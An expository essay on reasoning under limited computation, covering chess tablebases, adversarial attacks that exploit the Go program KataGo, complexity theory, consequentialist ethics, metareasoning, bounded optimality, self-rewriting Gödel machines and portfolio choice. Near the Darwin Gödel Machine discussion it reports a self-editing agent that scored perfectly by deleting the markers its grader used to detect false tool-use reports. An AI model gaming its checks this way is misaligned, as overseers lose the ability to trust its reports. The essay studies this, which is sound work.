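ChessBase's *8-piece endgame tablebases* (2022) reports the longest known forced wins. With seven pieces, one position takes 549 moves to reach checkmate. With eight, Bourzutschky found a position in which the winning side needs 584 moves just to reach a winning capture or promotion. He had searched only endings without pawns, so a longer win may exist. The 584-move win is optimal in a model of chess that leaves out the 50-move rule, which lets the losing side in a tournament claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

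People have also used the tables to settle old arguments. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could keep the draw on move 66 only by moving the bishop into the corner. Lichess says it took about thirty years to establish this conclusively, but anyone can now look it up in the tables.

### Superhuman play is not perfect play

When no table exists, people often judge a program by its results. Go is a good test of this. Players place stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

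One program learned to beat the Go program KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it, using KataGo's own neural network to predict its replies. Training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Yet the program loses to amateurs.

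KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of the time. They also tried nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns improving. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games against the final defender at a superhuman setting. Using a different type of neural network did not solve the problem either.

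No number of wins can prove that a player is perfect, because a single later blunder would disprove it. KataGo had improved by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused its weakness, because an opponent that shares the weakness never exploits it. Long experience against similar opponents can therefore leave serious faults undiscovered.

In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. He received a two-stone handicap, so the result is not evidence that KataGo errs from an even start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reported that before the match he had called winning an even game "currently impossible". Afterwards, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind.

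Backward induction labels every move in a lost position as a loss, so it treats them all as equally good. Against a human opponent, a move that sets a difficult problem is better than one that loses at once, but ranking such moves requires a theory of how that opponent makes mistakes.

### Why no quick method works for every position

Complexity theory deals with problems that can grow, so it studies chess on boards of any size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a perfect strategy for n×n chess requires time exponential in n*, studied chess on a board with n squares on each side and without the rule that ends long games in a draw. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is *EXPTIME-complete*.

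EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in at most 2 to the power p steps, where p is some polynomial in the length of the input. Generalized chess is in EXPTIME because the number of positions on an n-by-n board is at most exponential, and working backwards through all of them takes time polynomial in that number. Every other problem in EXPTIME can be translated quickly into generalized chess, just as every other problem in coNP can be translated quickly into the coNP-complete question about tours.

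We know that some EXPTIME problems have no polynomial-time solution. One is to decide whether a given program of length n, when it receives its own code as input, answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. We can decide this by running the program for that long. If a polynomial-time program could also decide it, we could write another fast program that gives the opposite answer, and pad its code until 2ⁿ steps are enough for it to finish. Given its own code, this program would answer "yes" exactly when it does not answer "yes", which is impossible. Blum used a similar trick to construct his problem without a fastest method.

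So no polynomial-time method can decide every position in generalized chess. This is proved, whether or not P equals NP. If P did equal NP, there would be a fast method for the travelling salesman problem but still none for generalized chess.

Certificates may not make a forced win easy to verify either. A winning sequence of moves does not prove that White can force a win, because Black might play differently. White needs a strategy that answers every reply, and writing it down can take exponential space. Another kind of certificate might be shorter, but if every winning position had one that was short and quick to check, generalized chess would be in NP. Every EXPTIME problem can be translated into generalized chess, so all of EXPTIME would then be in NP. Every NP problem is already in EXPTIME, since an algorithm can try all the short certificates in exponential time, so the two classes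 would be equal. Most theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has ruled it out.

These theorems do not show how hard ordinary chess is, because an 8-by-8 board has a fixed number of positions and, in principle, one enormous table could list the answer for each. The result for larger boards also depends on leaving out the draw rule. If games can last only a polynomial number of moves, a computer can explore one line at a time and reuse its memory. The problem is then in *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. With games limited in this way, a judge who knows only the rules could learn who should win by watching two perfect players. Proposals to have AI systems debate before a judge draw on this idea.

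### Does a novice have a duty to beat the champion?

If the best move exists but the player has no way to find it, is it still the move the player ought to make? The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder used chess to raise a similar problem for *objective consequentialism*, the view that people ought to do whatever would in fact have the best consequences, whether or not they can know what that is. Her argument in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997) runs as follows:

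1. If a person ought to do something, then they can do it.
2. Objective consequentialism tells people to produce the best consequences available to them.
3. People usually cannot produce the best consequences available to them.
4. So objective consequentialism tells people to do things that they have no obligation to do, and we should reject it.

The first premise is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. The third premise sounds contradictory because it calls something available to people who cannot produce it. Howard-Snyder defends it with a chess game against Karpov. She can make each move in many sequences, at least one of which would beat him, but she cannot beat him. Even if someone's career depended on her winning, she would have no duty to win, though perhaps she would have a duty to try.

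The example works even if perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Karpov is human, so some sequence of moves would probably lead him into a mistake, but the novice has no way of knowing which one.

Erik Carlson replied first to the third premise, doubting that people are typically unable to produce the best consequences. He also argued that even if there is a sense in which they cannot, objective consequentialism does not require them to do so in that sense. Chess can illustrate the second point. The theory requires the novice to play a particular sequence of moves that happens to win, and she is able to make each of those moves, but it does not also require her to have the skill to beat champions.

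Another reply concerns the second premise. If the theory applies only to actions a person can perform, it can never require an impossible one. Qizilbash, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, calls this the theory's chief defence and says Howard-Snyder did not take it seriously enough. But he still rejects the theory, because he thinks other arguments from "ought implies can" work even against the restricted version.

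Vuko Andrić also defends the theory's compatibility with "ought implies can", although he criticizes Carlson's objections. He points out that the argument depends on what an ability is and on whether knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts.

If I don't know the combination to a safe, I can turn the dial to the right numbers, but I can't open the safe except by luck. If "can" means only that some sequence of movements within my power would succeed, then I can open the safe and the novice can beat Karpov, so the third premise is false. If "can" means being able to do it reliably when I try, the third premise is plausible, but a defender may deny that "ought" implies "can" in that demanding sense. The first premise seems most obvious in cases such as the non-swimmer's, where no movement within the person's power would succeed.

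Howard-Snyder's argument therefore does not clearly refute the theory, but it makes the theory harder to use to tell people what to do, since someone who asks for the combination learns nothing from hearing that they ought to open the safe.

### The drug that is certainly not the best

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave a clearer example of this difficulty in 1991. A doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

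The doctor should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows it is not objectively best, because either B or C would do better. Choosing the drug most likely to be best would mean prescribing B or C, each of which has a 50% chance of being best and a 50% chance of killing the patient. Suppose a full cure is worth 10, partial relief 8, and death −1,000. The expected value of B or C is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495, compared with 8 for A. Jackson concluded that the right action is the one with the highest expected value, given the agent's own probabilities.

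Defenders of objective consequentialism can answer with a distinction Eugene Bales drew in 1971. A *standard of rightness* states what makes an action right, while a *decision procedure* is a way of choosing. The same theory need not supply both. In chess, the label from backward induction is the standard, and players choose moves by procedures such as counting pieces and looking a few moves ahead. Nobody thinks the standard is mistaken because players cannot compute it. We can even use it to assess their procedures, by checking in the tablebases how often a procedure finds the right move.

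This works less well for the doctor. By the standard, she acts wrongly in prescribing A, and she knows it beforehand. Defenders can say that she does wrong but deserves no blame. Jackson objects that a theory of right action should help answer the question she faces, which is what to do with the information she has. Both sides would have her prescribe A, so they disagree about whether "right" should describe the act that meets the standard or the best choice given her information.

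Moving to expected value makes the theory easier to apply to the doctor's choice, but Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that it does not make the theory easier to apply in general. To find the action with the highest expected value, an agent must list every available action and all its possible outcomes, assign each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, and add up the results for each action. No real person can do this for an ordinary decision. The objection that agents cannot apply objective consequentialism therefore also counts against the expected-value version.

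Feldman argues convincingly that agents can't use expected value as a general guide, though rough comparisons are often good enough in particular cases. The doctor doesn't need exact numbers, because A is the best choice as long as partial relief is worth more than the average of a cure and a death. Someone who defends expected value as a standard but uses rules of thumb to decide is making the same distinction as Bales.

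A player studying a chess position without an endgame table faces an extreme form of the problem. Unlike the doctor, who lacks a fact about the drugs, the player lacks only the time to work out what the board and the rules imply. Standard decision theory ignores that difficulty, as it does with Savage's remote digit of π. If White has a forced win, the theory assigns the highest expected value to a winning move, just as the objective standard does. Jackson's proposal helps an agent who is missing facts, but an agent who is short of computing time needs probabilities that allow for unfinished calculations. The player must also decide how long to keep calculating.

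### Consequences that nobody can foresee

A chess player can eventually use a tablebase to check whether a move was right. Most decisions have no equivalent, as James Lenman argued in 2000. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Even ordinary actions can change who meets whom and which children are born, and the effects continue for as long as there are people. We can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. Lenman concluded that we are clueless about which of our actions have the best consequences overall, and that foreseeable effects give a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act.

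One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant's birth, but killing her might do so just as easily by changing other people's lives. If the agent has no evidence that the unforeseeable effects favour either option, their expected difference is zero, and the agent need only compare the foreseeable effects.

Suppose the foreseeable effects make one action better than another by 1 unit, and the difference in hidden effects follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. The action's expected advantage is still 1 unit, which gives the agent a good reason to choose it, but the probability that it is objectively better is only about 50.04%.

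Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on a controversial principle, that unknown possibilities should be treated as equally likely. Hilary Greaves defended the principle in 2016 for cases like the bandit's, where the agent has no reason to expect the hidden effects to go one way rather than the other. She thought it was harder to apply in other cases. Someone who gives money to prevent child deaths has some reason to think that the gift will affect the future size of the population, and there are arguments that this would be good and arguments that it would be bad. The agent has no clear way to weigh them, so there is no symmetry that would let the effects cancel.

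## A delivery robot deciding when to stop planning

An agent whose thinking takes time has to decide when to stop planning and act, like a chess player who is short of time. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) illustrates this problem with a robot that delivers packages in an office building during an eight-hour working day. The paper dates from the late 1980s, when the best-known algorithms needed hours to find a shortest solution to a fifteen-tile sliding puzzle.

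The robot has the same eight hours for planning and delivering, so a good plan can come too late. Hansson and Mayer compare this to a general choosing between two colonels. One promises a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other a riskier one in under three hours. If both plans were ready, the general would almost certainly take the first. But he has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and if time is short enough he should pick the faster one.

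### Two arguments that the robot cannot guarantee its plan

Hansson and Mayer first argue that the robot will run out of time. To guarantee a shortest route, it must find the route and verify that no shorter one exists. They assume that verification time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so in a large enough building, verification would take more than eight hours.

That is true, but every task takes more than eight hours if it is large enough. Hansson and Mayer themselves point out that in a large enough building, the robot could not visit every office in a day even with the best plan. The argument therefore depends on which becomes too slow first as the building grows, proving the route optimal or making the deliveries. If each delivery takes two minutes, the robot can make at most 240 stops a day, and modern solvers usually prove a tour of that size optimal within minutes.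 Checking that a tour is the shortest is coNP-complete, so nobody can promise quick proofs for every map, but most buildings are not worst cases. The argument is stronger if packages have deadlines or new ones keep arriving, because each change to the problem may require a new proof.

The second argument applies even to a robot with unlimited time, provided it would rather use less of it. It runs as follows:

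1. The quality of a solution depends on both the route and the computing time, which Hansson and Mayer measure by the number of places the program examines.
2. A program that returns the best solution must examine every place on its route, or it could not describe the route.
3. It must examine no other places. If it did, a program that returned the same route without examining them would be better.
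4. A program that examines only the places on one route knows nothing about the others, so it cannot verify that none of them is shorter.

If this is right, verifying that a solution is the best one makes it no longer the best.

The fourth step assumes, as Hansson and Mayer state, that the program can learn where a move leads only by trying it in the search, and that any other way of considering the move counts as examining a place. But an agent can often exclude alternatives without generating them. Suppose the corridors form a grid and the robot has to go three blocks east and four blocks north. Every route is at least three plus four, or seven, blocks long, so once the program finds a seven-block route, it can prove that no other route is shorter without generating the rest. Nutrient prices excluded infinitely many diets in a similar way. Hansson and Mayer acknowledge that search methods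 can discard many paths at once.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the addition takes time too. If a check takes any time and does not change the plan, the same plan without the check is slightly better. But the robot cannot simply choose the best route without checking, because it doesn't know which route that is and could pick it only by luck. It is fairer to compare planning methods that the robot could adopt with the knowledge it has. A check can then be worth the time it takes, because on some days it prevents a bad route.

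### What another minute of planning is worth

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about how much, and about what, to reason. Its basic quantity is the value of a computation, which *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) defines as an expected increase in the value of the agent's options. Subtracting the cost of the time gives the net value:

net value = expected value of the choice after computing − expected value of the best choice now − cost of the time

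Suppose the robot can take a corridor, which always takes 20 minutes, or a lift route, which takes 10 minutes if the lift is free and 40 if it is busy. The lift's schedule is in the robot's memory, but working out whether the lift will be free takes 2 minutes. If the lift has a 50% chance of being free, the lift route takes 25 minutes on average, so without calculating the robot should use the corridor. If it calculates first, it will use the lift only when the lift is free, and the trip will average ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 minutes. The calculation shortens the average trip by 5 minutes and takes 2, so it saves 3 minutes overall.

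| Chance that the lift is free | Best choice without calculating | Average after calculating | Saving before the 2-minute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | corridor, 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 minute |
| 50% | corridor, 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90% | lift, 13 minutes | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |

The saving is greatest when the chance is two in three, because the two routes then take the same time on average. A calculation saves nothing if it cannot change the choice. For example, if the lift route took at least 25 minutes even with a free lift, the robot should take the corridor without looking at the schedule.

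Judging computations one at a time can mislead the robot. Suppose the other route uses two lifts and takes 10 minutes if both are free but 60 otherwise. Each lift is free half the time, and checking one takes a minute. Even if the first lift is free, the route still takes 35 minutes on average, so the robot would use the 20-minute corridor and the first check looks worthless. Yet checking both lifts would cut the average travel time to 17.5 minutes. The robot needs the second check only if the first lift is free, so checking takes 1.5 minutes on average and the robot saves a minute overall. To find this saving, it has to consider sequences of computations, which is another planning problem.

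### Deciding how long to decide

The economist John Conlisk described the resulting infinite regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). Call the original problem P. If solving P uses scarce resources, a rational agent should instead solve a larger problem, F(P), which is to choose well after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. But solving F(P) uses scarce resources too, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) lists the scarcity of deliberation as one of Conlisk's four grounds for bounded rationality.

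The later problems are not necessarily easier than the first. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes the problem of choosing the best computations as "often more difficult" than the original one. The robot with the lift was lucky that it needed only a few multiplications to determine whether two minutes of work would be worthwhile.

Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that economists can still model an agent in this position. He constructed the hierarchy of decisions about how to decide and gave conditions under which it reaches a point where another level adds nothing new. An economist can then describe the agent as choosing optimally, given its own view of the problem and of its ability to reason. The result helps economists model the robot's choice, but the robot would still have to make it.

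A robot that uses Simon's satisficing avoids the regress because it never has to work out whether more planning would be worthwhile. It might accept the first plan that delivers every package by five o'clock. Like the packer who wants at least 45, it doesn't have to rule out anything better. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that the search takes no longer when there are more options, as long as the share of good ones stays the same. If one plan in a hundred is good enough, a robot that draws plans at random needs about a hundred draws on average, whether there are ten thousand plans or a billion. To find the best plan by inspection, it would have to look at all of them.

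The case for satisficing is strongest when exceeding the standard gains nothing. If nobody reads the post before five, a plan that finishes at two is no better than one that finishes at five. If early delivery matters, the designer has to choose the standard with care, and deciding how much thought to give that choice brings back the regress.

Some AI agents also start with little effort and add more only when a check fails. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) tested this approach on 121 simulated software edits. It succeeded every time and used 85% less effort than the strongest alternative, which also succeeded every time but gathered as much context as it could first. The simulator held editing ability constant, so the result mainly shows a reduction in unnecessary reading. The approach also relies on a check that catches bad work, and an agent with a weak check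 would stop too soon.

### The best program instead of the best plan

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is to stop asking which action or computation is best and ask which program is. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it performs at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Formally, let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected value of what happens when M runs program l. A bounded-optimal program is then

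l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

where "argmax" means the program for which V is highest. The time a program spends thinking is already in V, because the world moves on in the meantime. A program that finds perfect chess moves but loses on time scores badly.

An optimal program always exists if the machine has finite memory. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one.

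For simple agents, they could prove what the best program is. Suppose the robot has three planning procedures:

| Procedure | Planning time | Delivery time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Medium | 6 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Thorough | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

If each minute of planning delays the robot by a minute, the best program runs only the medium procedure, which saves 29 minutes after subtracting planning time, compared with 19 for the quick one and 10 for the thorough one. If the robot must leave in exactly five minutes, the quick procedure is best because it is the only one that finishes in time.

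If the robot may have to leave at any moment in the next ten minutes, with every moment equally likely, it should run the quick procedure and then the medium one. It leaves with the quick plan 60% of the time and the medium plan 30% of the time, so it saves an average of 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 22.5 minutes. The quick procedure alone would save an average of 18 minutes, and the medium one alone 14. Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage in a simulated mail-sorting machine, which had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

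Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined an asymptotic version that ignores constant factors in speed, as complexity theory does. Let V\*(l, M, n, **E**) be the worst result of program l in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast as M. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

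V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

In other words, on hard enough problems the program needs only a machine that is faster by some fixed factor to match any rival.

This looser standard makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The combined program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a specialized program answers after t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t seconds is less than 2t, so all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore has an answer at least as good by time t, even if the deadline isn't given in advance.

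The main objection to bounded optimality is that somebody has to find the best program and show that it is the best. The robot no longer has to solve the regress, but its designer, who is also a bounded agent, has to search through so many possible programs that their number has 20 million digits.

A partial answer is for the designer to prove the program optimal in advance. The designer may have months rather than the robot's minutes, and one proof covers every day the robot works. For programs that run procedures in sequence, Russell and Subramanian's methods find the best order in time that grows no faster than the cube of the number of procedures, for several common kinds of deadline. A designer who learns the procedures from trials can also get a weaker guarantee. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best procedure of the same speed, and each estimate of quality is within δ of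 the truth, the finished program is within ε + 2δ of the optimum. But these results cover small families of programs and assume that the designer knows what the robot will face. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach for larger families.

### Letting evolution do the work

Psychologists use a similar idea to explain how people think. In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's theory of *resource rationality*, people use the mental strategy that best balances the quality of their decisions against the time and effort needed to reach them. Rules of thumb that look like errors may then be good uses of limited time. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution has already found a good mechanism for most decisions, so they do not suppose that people work out this trade-off each time.

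Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that this only moves the hard problem from making decisions to designing the agent. They prove that finding a resource-rational design for a given environment is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no efficient process can do it reliably in every environment, including evolution, which they treat as a randomized search. An agent that tries every option and picks the best is easy to design, because a short program can describe it, but it would be too slow to be practical.

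Evolution's search for a design can be hard even if the design only has to be adequate. An earlier paper, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), studied sets of simple rules that pick an action from a few cues, with a limit on the number and size of the rules. With 40 possible events and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ such sets, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. Finding a set that acts satisfactorily in some fixed share of situations is NP-hard, however small that share is. The problem stays hard with only two actions, and also when the environment changes one detail at a time and a good set always exists.

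These results rule out a general method, but they do not show that evolution failed in the environment people actually live in, where good rules may be easier to find. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way like this, but say that nobody has yet explained how. Until someone does, an appeal to evolution gives little reason to believe that a particular mental habit is the best use of limited resources. There is separate evidence that simple rules can beat optimization at predicting new data, but it is not about how anyone finds those rules.

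The philosopher David Thorstad proposed a different way out of the regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022). He judges the action and the deliberation that led to it separately, each by its own standard. The robot may have been right to stop planning after six minutes and still have set off on a route that it had good reason to reject. It was right to stop if stopping was reasonable in the circumstances, even if it never deliberated about when to stop, just as a person can be right to catch a falling cup without first deciding whether to think about it. The regress does not start, because no level requires the agent to have solved the level above.

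Thorstad's separation allows rational deliberation to produce an irrational action, which some people will find odd. If we instead called an action rational whenever sound deliberation produced it, we could not criticize the robot's route once we had approved of its planning. I think that is a drawback, and Thorstad's separation avoids it. But like Bales's distinction between a standard and a decision procedure, the separation helps us judge an agent more than it helps a designer decide when the robot should stop planning.

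### Proving that a fact does not matter

A robot can save time by ignoring information, but proving that it can safely do so may take longer than using the information. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives the example of a delivery form with an address and a field for whether the customer must sign. Without the signature field, two orders can look the same even though the courier may leave one parcel at the door and must hand the other to the customer. One such pair is enough to prove that the field matters, but proving that a field does not matter requires ruling out every such pair.

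Simas shows that this check is coNP-complete when a compact program computes the value of each action, even if there are only two actions. One test used a program that recognizes handwritten digits from images of 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to give the same answers as all 16, but 15 are necessary if any of the 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images may occur. Simas could establish this without checking every image because the program was a decision tree, whose branches divide the images into a manageable number of groups. With a program of unknown structure, the results on the 510 test images might have been the only evidence available.

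Deciding whether to gather more information can also be hard. A designer may have to choose the robot's sensors before knowing what jobs it will do. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest factor, across all possible payoffs, by which perfect information could multiply an agent's expected payoff. In their example, a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer cannot tell which. If buying a good car and refusing a bad one are each worth 1 and mistakes are worth 0, the buyer expects ½ without an inspection and 1 with it. The inspection multiplies the expected payoff by 2, and no other payoffs give a higher factor.

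For larger decision trees, deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. It becomes easy if only a few situations look alike to the agent at any one time. The result does not apply to a robot that already knows its payoffs. If the whole decision tree is written out and the robot forgets nothing, it can calculate what perfect information is worth by working backwards from the outcomes. But in practice, the tree is usually far too large to write out.

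### Whether people think longer when it pays

Online chess servers record how long each move takes, which lets researchers test whether people use their thinking time sensibly. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million games from Lichess. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose one move after looking a single step ahead and another after a much deeper search. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the second move improved the player's chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search.

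In all 11 time settings, players took longer on positions where deeper search added more to the chance of winning. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on positions where it added 40 percentage points than on positions where it added nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time more, though the effect of strength was modest.

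A player cannot know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the average benefit, given uncertainty about each move. This estimate matched thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players often thought longer in positions where deeper search could easily have changed their first choice, even though it ended up confirming it. That is reasonable, as it is for the robot to check a lift that turns out to be busy.

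The study shows that people tend to think longer when thinking is more valuable. It does not show that they think for the best length of time, since a player could spend longer on critical positions and still not spend nearly long enough. It also does not show that players calculate the value of a computation. Russek and colleagues claim only that behaviour resembles the result of such a calculation, and a trained habit could produce the same behaviour without any regress.

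The disadvantage of thinking longer in chess is also hard to measure. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) points out that both players can think while one player's clock runs. The player whose turn it is uses up time while the opponent also prepares, so it can be best to move before finishing the analysis.

### Rewriting a program only with proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program he called a *Gödel machine*. It starts with axioms about its hardware, code, environment and goal, and searches for proofs from them. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now has a higher expected value than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

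This condition accounts for the resources that deliberation uses. Continuing to search might lead to a better change later, so the proof has to show that switching now is worth more than waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms. The regress stops because one proof compares switching now with everything the current program might do instead.

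The guarantee doesn't limit how long the machine will search before it changes anything. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there may also be useful changes that the machine can never prove useful. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful change is an improvement. For a complex program in an ordinary environment, proving that a change will help is usually infeasible.

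Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system is a programming agent that edits its own code, though not the language model it runs on. It tests each new version on programming problems and archives versions that work, including some with lower scores, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%.

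A higher score is evidence that a version is better, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. In one experiment, researchers scored versions on whether their output still included false reports of using tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these reports. A Gödel machine with that score as its goal could have made the same change, with a valid proof that it was an improvement.

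## Dividing savings among funds: when the data cannot show which choice is best

A saver dividing money among funds lacks data, whereas the delivery robot had the lift schedule in memory and lacked only the time to work out what it implied. A computer can find the best split almost instantly given an accurate description of how the funds behave, but learning how they behave can take centuries of returns.

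The standard method comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who published it in 1952. It assumes that an investor wants a high average return and a low *variance*, the average squared distance of the return from its own mean, which serves as the measure of risk. The computer needs each fund's average return and variance, and the correlations, which describe how closely the funds move together. It then looks for the split with the highest value of

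average return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

With the true figures, the optimum is easy to prove. Take two uncorrelated funds with the same average return, so that only risk matters. Their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances) are 20 and 10 percentage points a year. If a share w of the money goes into the riskier fund, the variance is

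400w² + 100(1 − w)² = 500(w − 0.2)² + 80

Putting 20% in the riskier fund gives a variance of 80. No split has a lower variance, because the variance of any split is 80 plus a square, and a square is never negative. Computers can also prove which split is best among hundreds of funds.

That proof took the 20, the 10 and the zero correlation as given. Investors have to estimate these figures from past returns, and *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) notes that although the model is easy to solve, portfolios computed from samples vary widely in performance. A small error in an estimate can greatly change how the money is split. Suppose two assets each have an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best split is half in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9% instead, Markowitz's formula puts 635% of the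 money in the first and −535% in the second. A negative share means borrowing an asset and selling it, which is called short selling.

### Fourteen models against an equal split

That example comes from *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), the working paper version of a well-known test. The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compared 14 optimizing models with the rule of putting an equal share of the money into each asset. Some of the models pull extreme estimates towards a common value, some rule out short selling, and some leave out average returns and minimize only the variance.

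The test used seven sets of monthly returns on assets such as US industries and national share indexes. For each month, the researchers estimated each model's inputs from the previous 120 months, computed its portfolio, and recorded how that portfolio performed the following month. This meant they tested each portfolio on returns they had not used to compute it.

They judged the results by three measures. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation. The *certainty equivalent* is the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. *Turnover* is the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split on any of these measures.

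The monthly Sharpe ratios in the working paper show how much Markowitz's plain method lost through estimation:

| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz from past data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| 24 US share portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The optimal split chosen with hindsight was far better than the equal split. Without hindsight, the method did worse than the equal split on every set of data, partly because it chose absurd portfolios. In the industry data, the share of money in one holding reached about −3.8 million per cent. Models that ignored average returns and restricted short selling did much better than the plain method. DeMiguel and colleagues used the equal split as a benchmark that a more complicated method ought to beat, not as a recommendation to savers.

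They also worked out how much data Markowitz's method needs to beat it on average. If the investor knows the variances and correlations but not the average returns, the equal split wins when

S² − E² < N/M

Here S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, E is the Sharpe ratio of the equal split, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side reflects what the equal split loses by ignoring differences among the assets. The right side reflects the loss from estimation errors, which grows as there are more averages to estimate and shrinks with more months of data.

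For the US share market, they set S at 0.15 and E at 0.12, so the left side is 0.0225 − 0.0144 = 0.0081. With 25 assets, M must exceed 25/0.0081, or about 3,086 months (257 years). With 50 assets, it would take twice as long. Estimating the variances and correlations as well makes the wait somewhat longer. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached a similar figure of 3,205 months by a different method, assuming that the equal split achieves 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio.

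The figure of 3,000 months depends on the values of S and E. If S is 0.40 and E is 0.20, just over 200 months are enough. An investor needs more data when there is less to gain from optimizing. In one of the simulated markets, the equal split came within about 2% of the best Sharpe ratio, and the optimizer needed 29,227 months to overtake it.

### Five hundred years to find the better fund

The same difficulty arises with two funds and no optimization at all. Suppose fund A returns 0.1 percentage points a month more than fund B on average, and the monthly difference between them has a standard deviation of 4 points. After n months, the typical error in the average difference is 4/√n. To count as significant at the usual 95% level, an average has to be at least 1.96 times that error away from zero:

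0.1 ≥ 1.96 × 4/√n, so n ≥ (1.96 × 4/0.1)² ≈ 6,100 months

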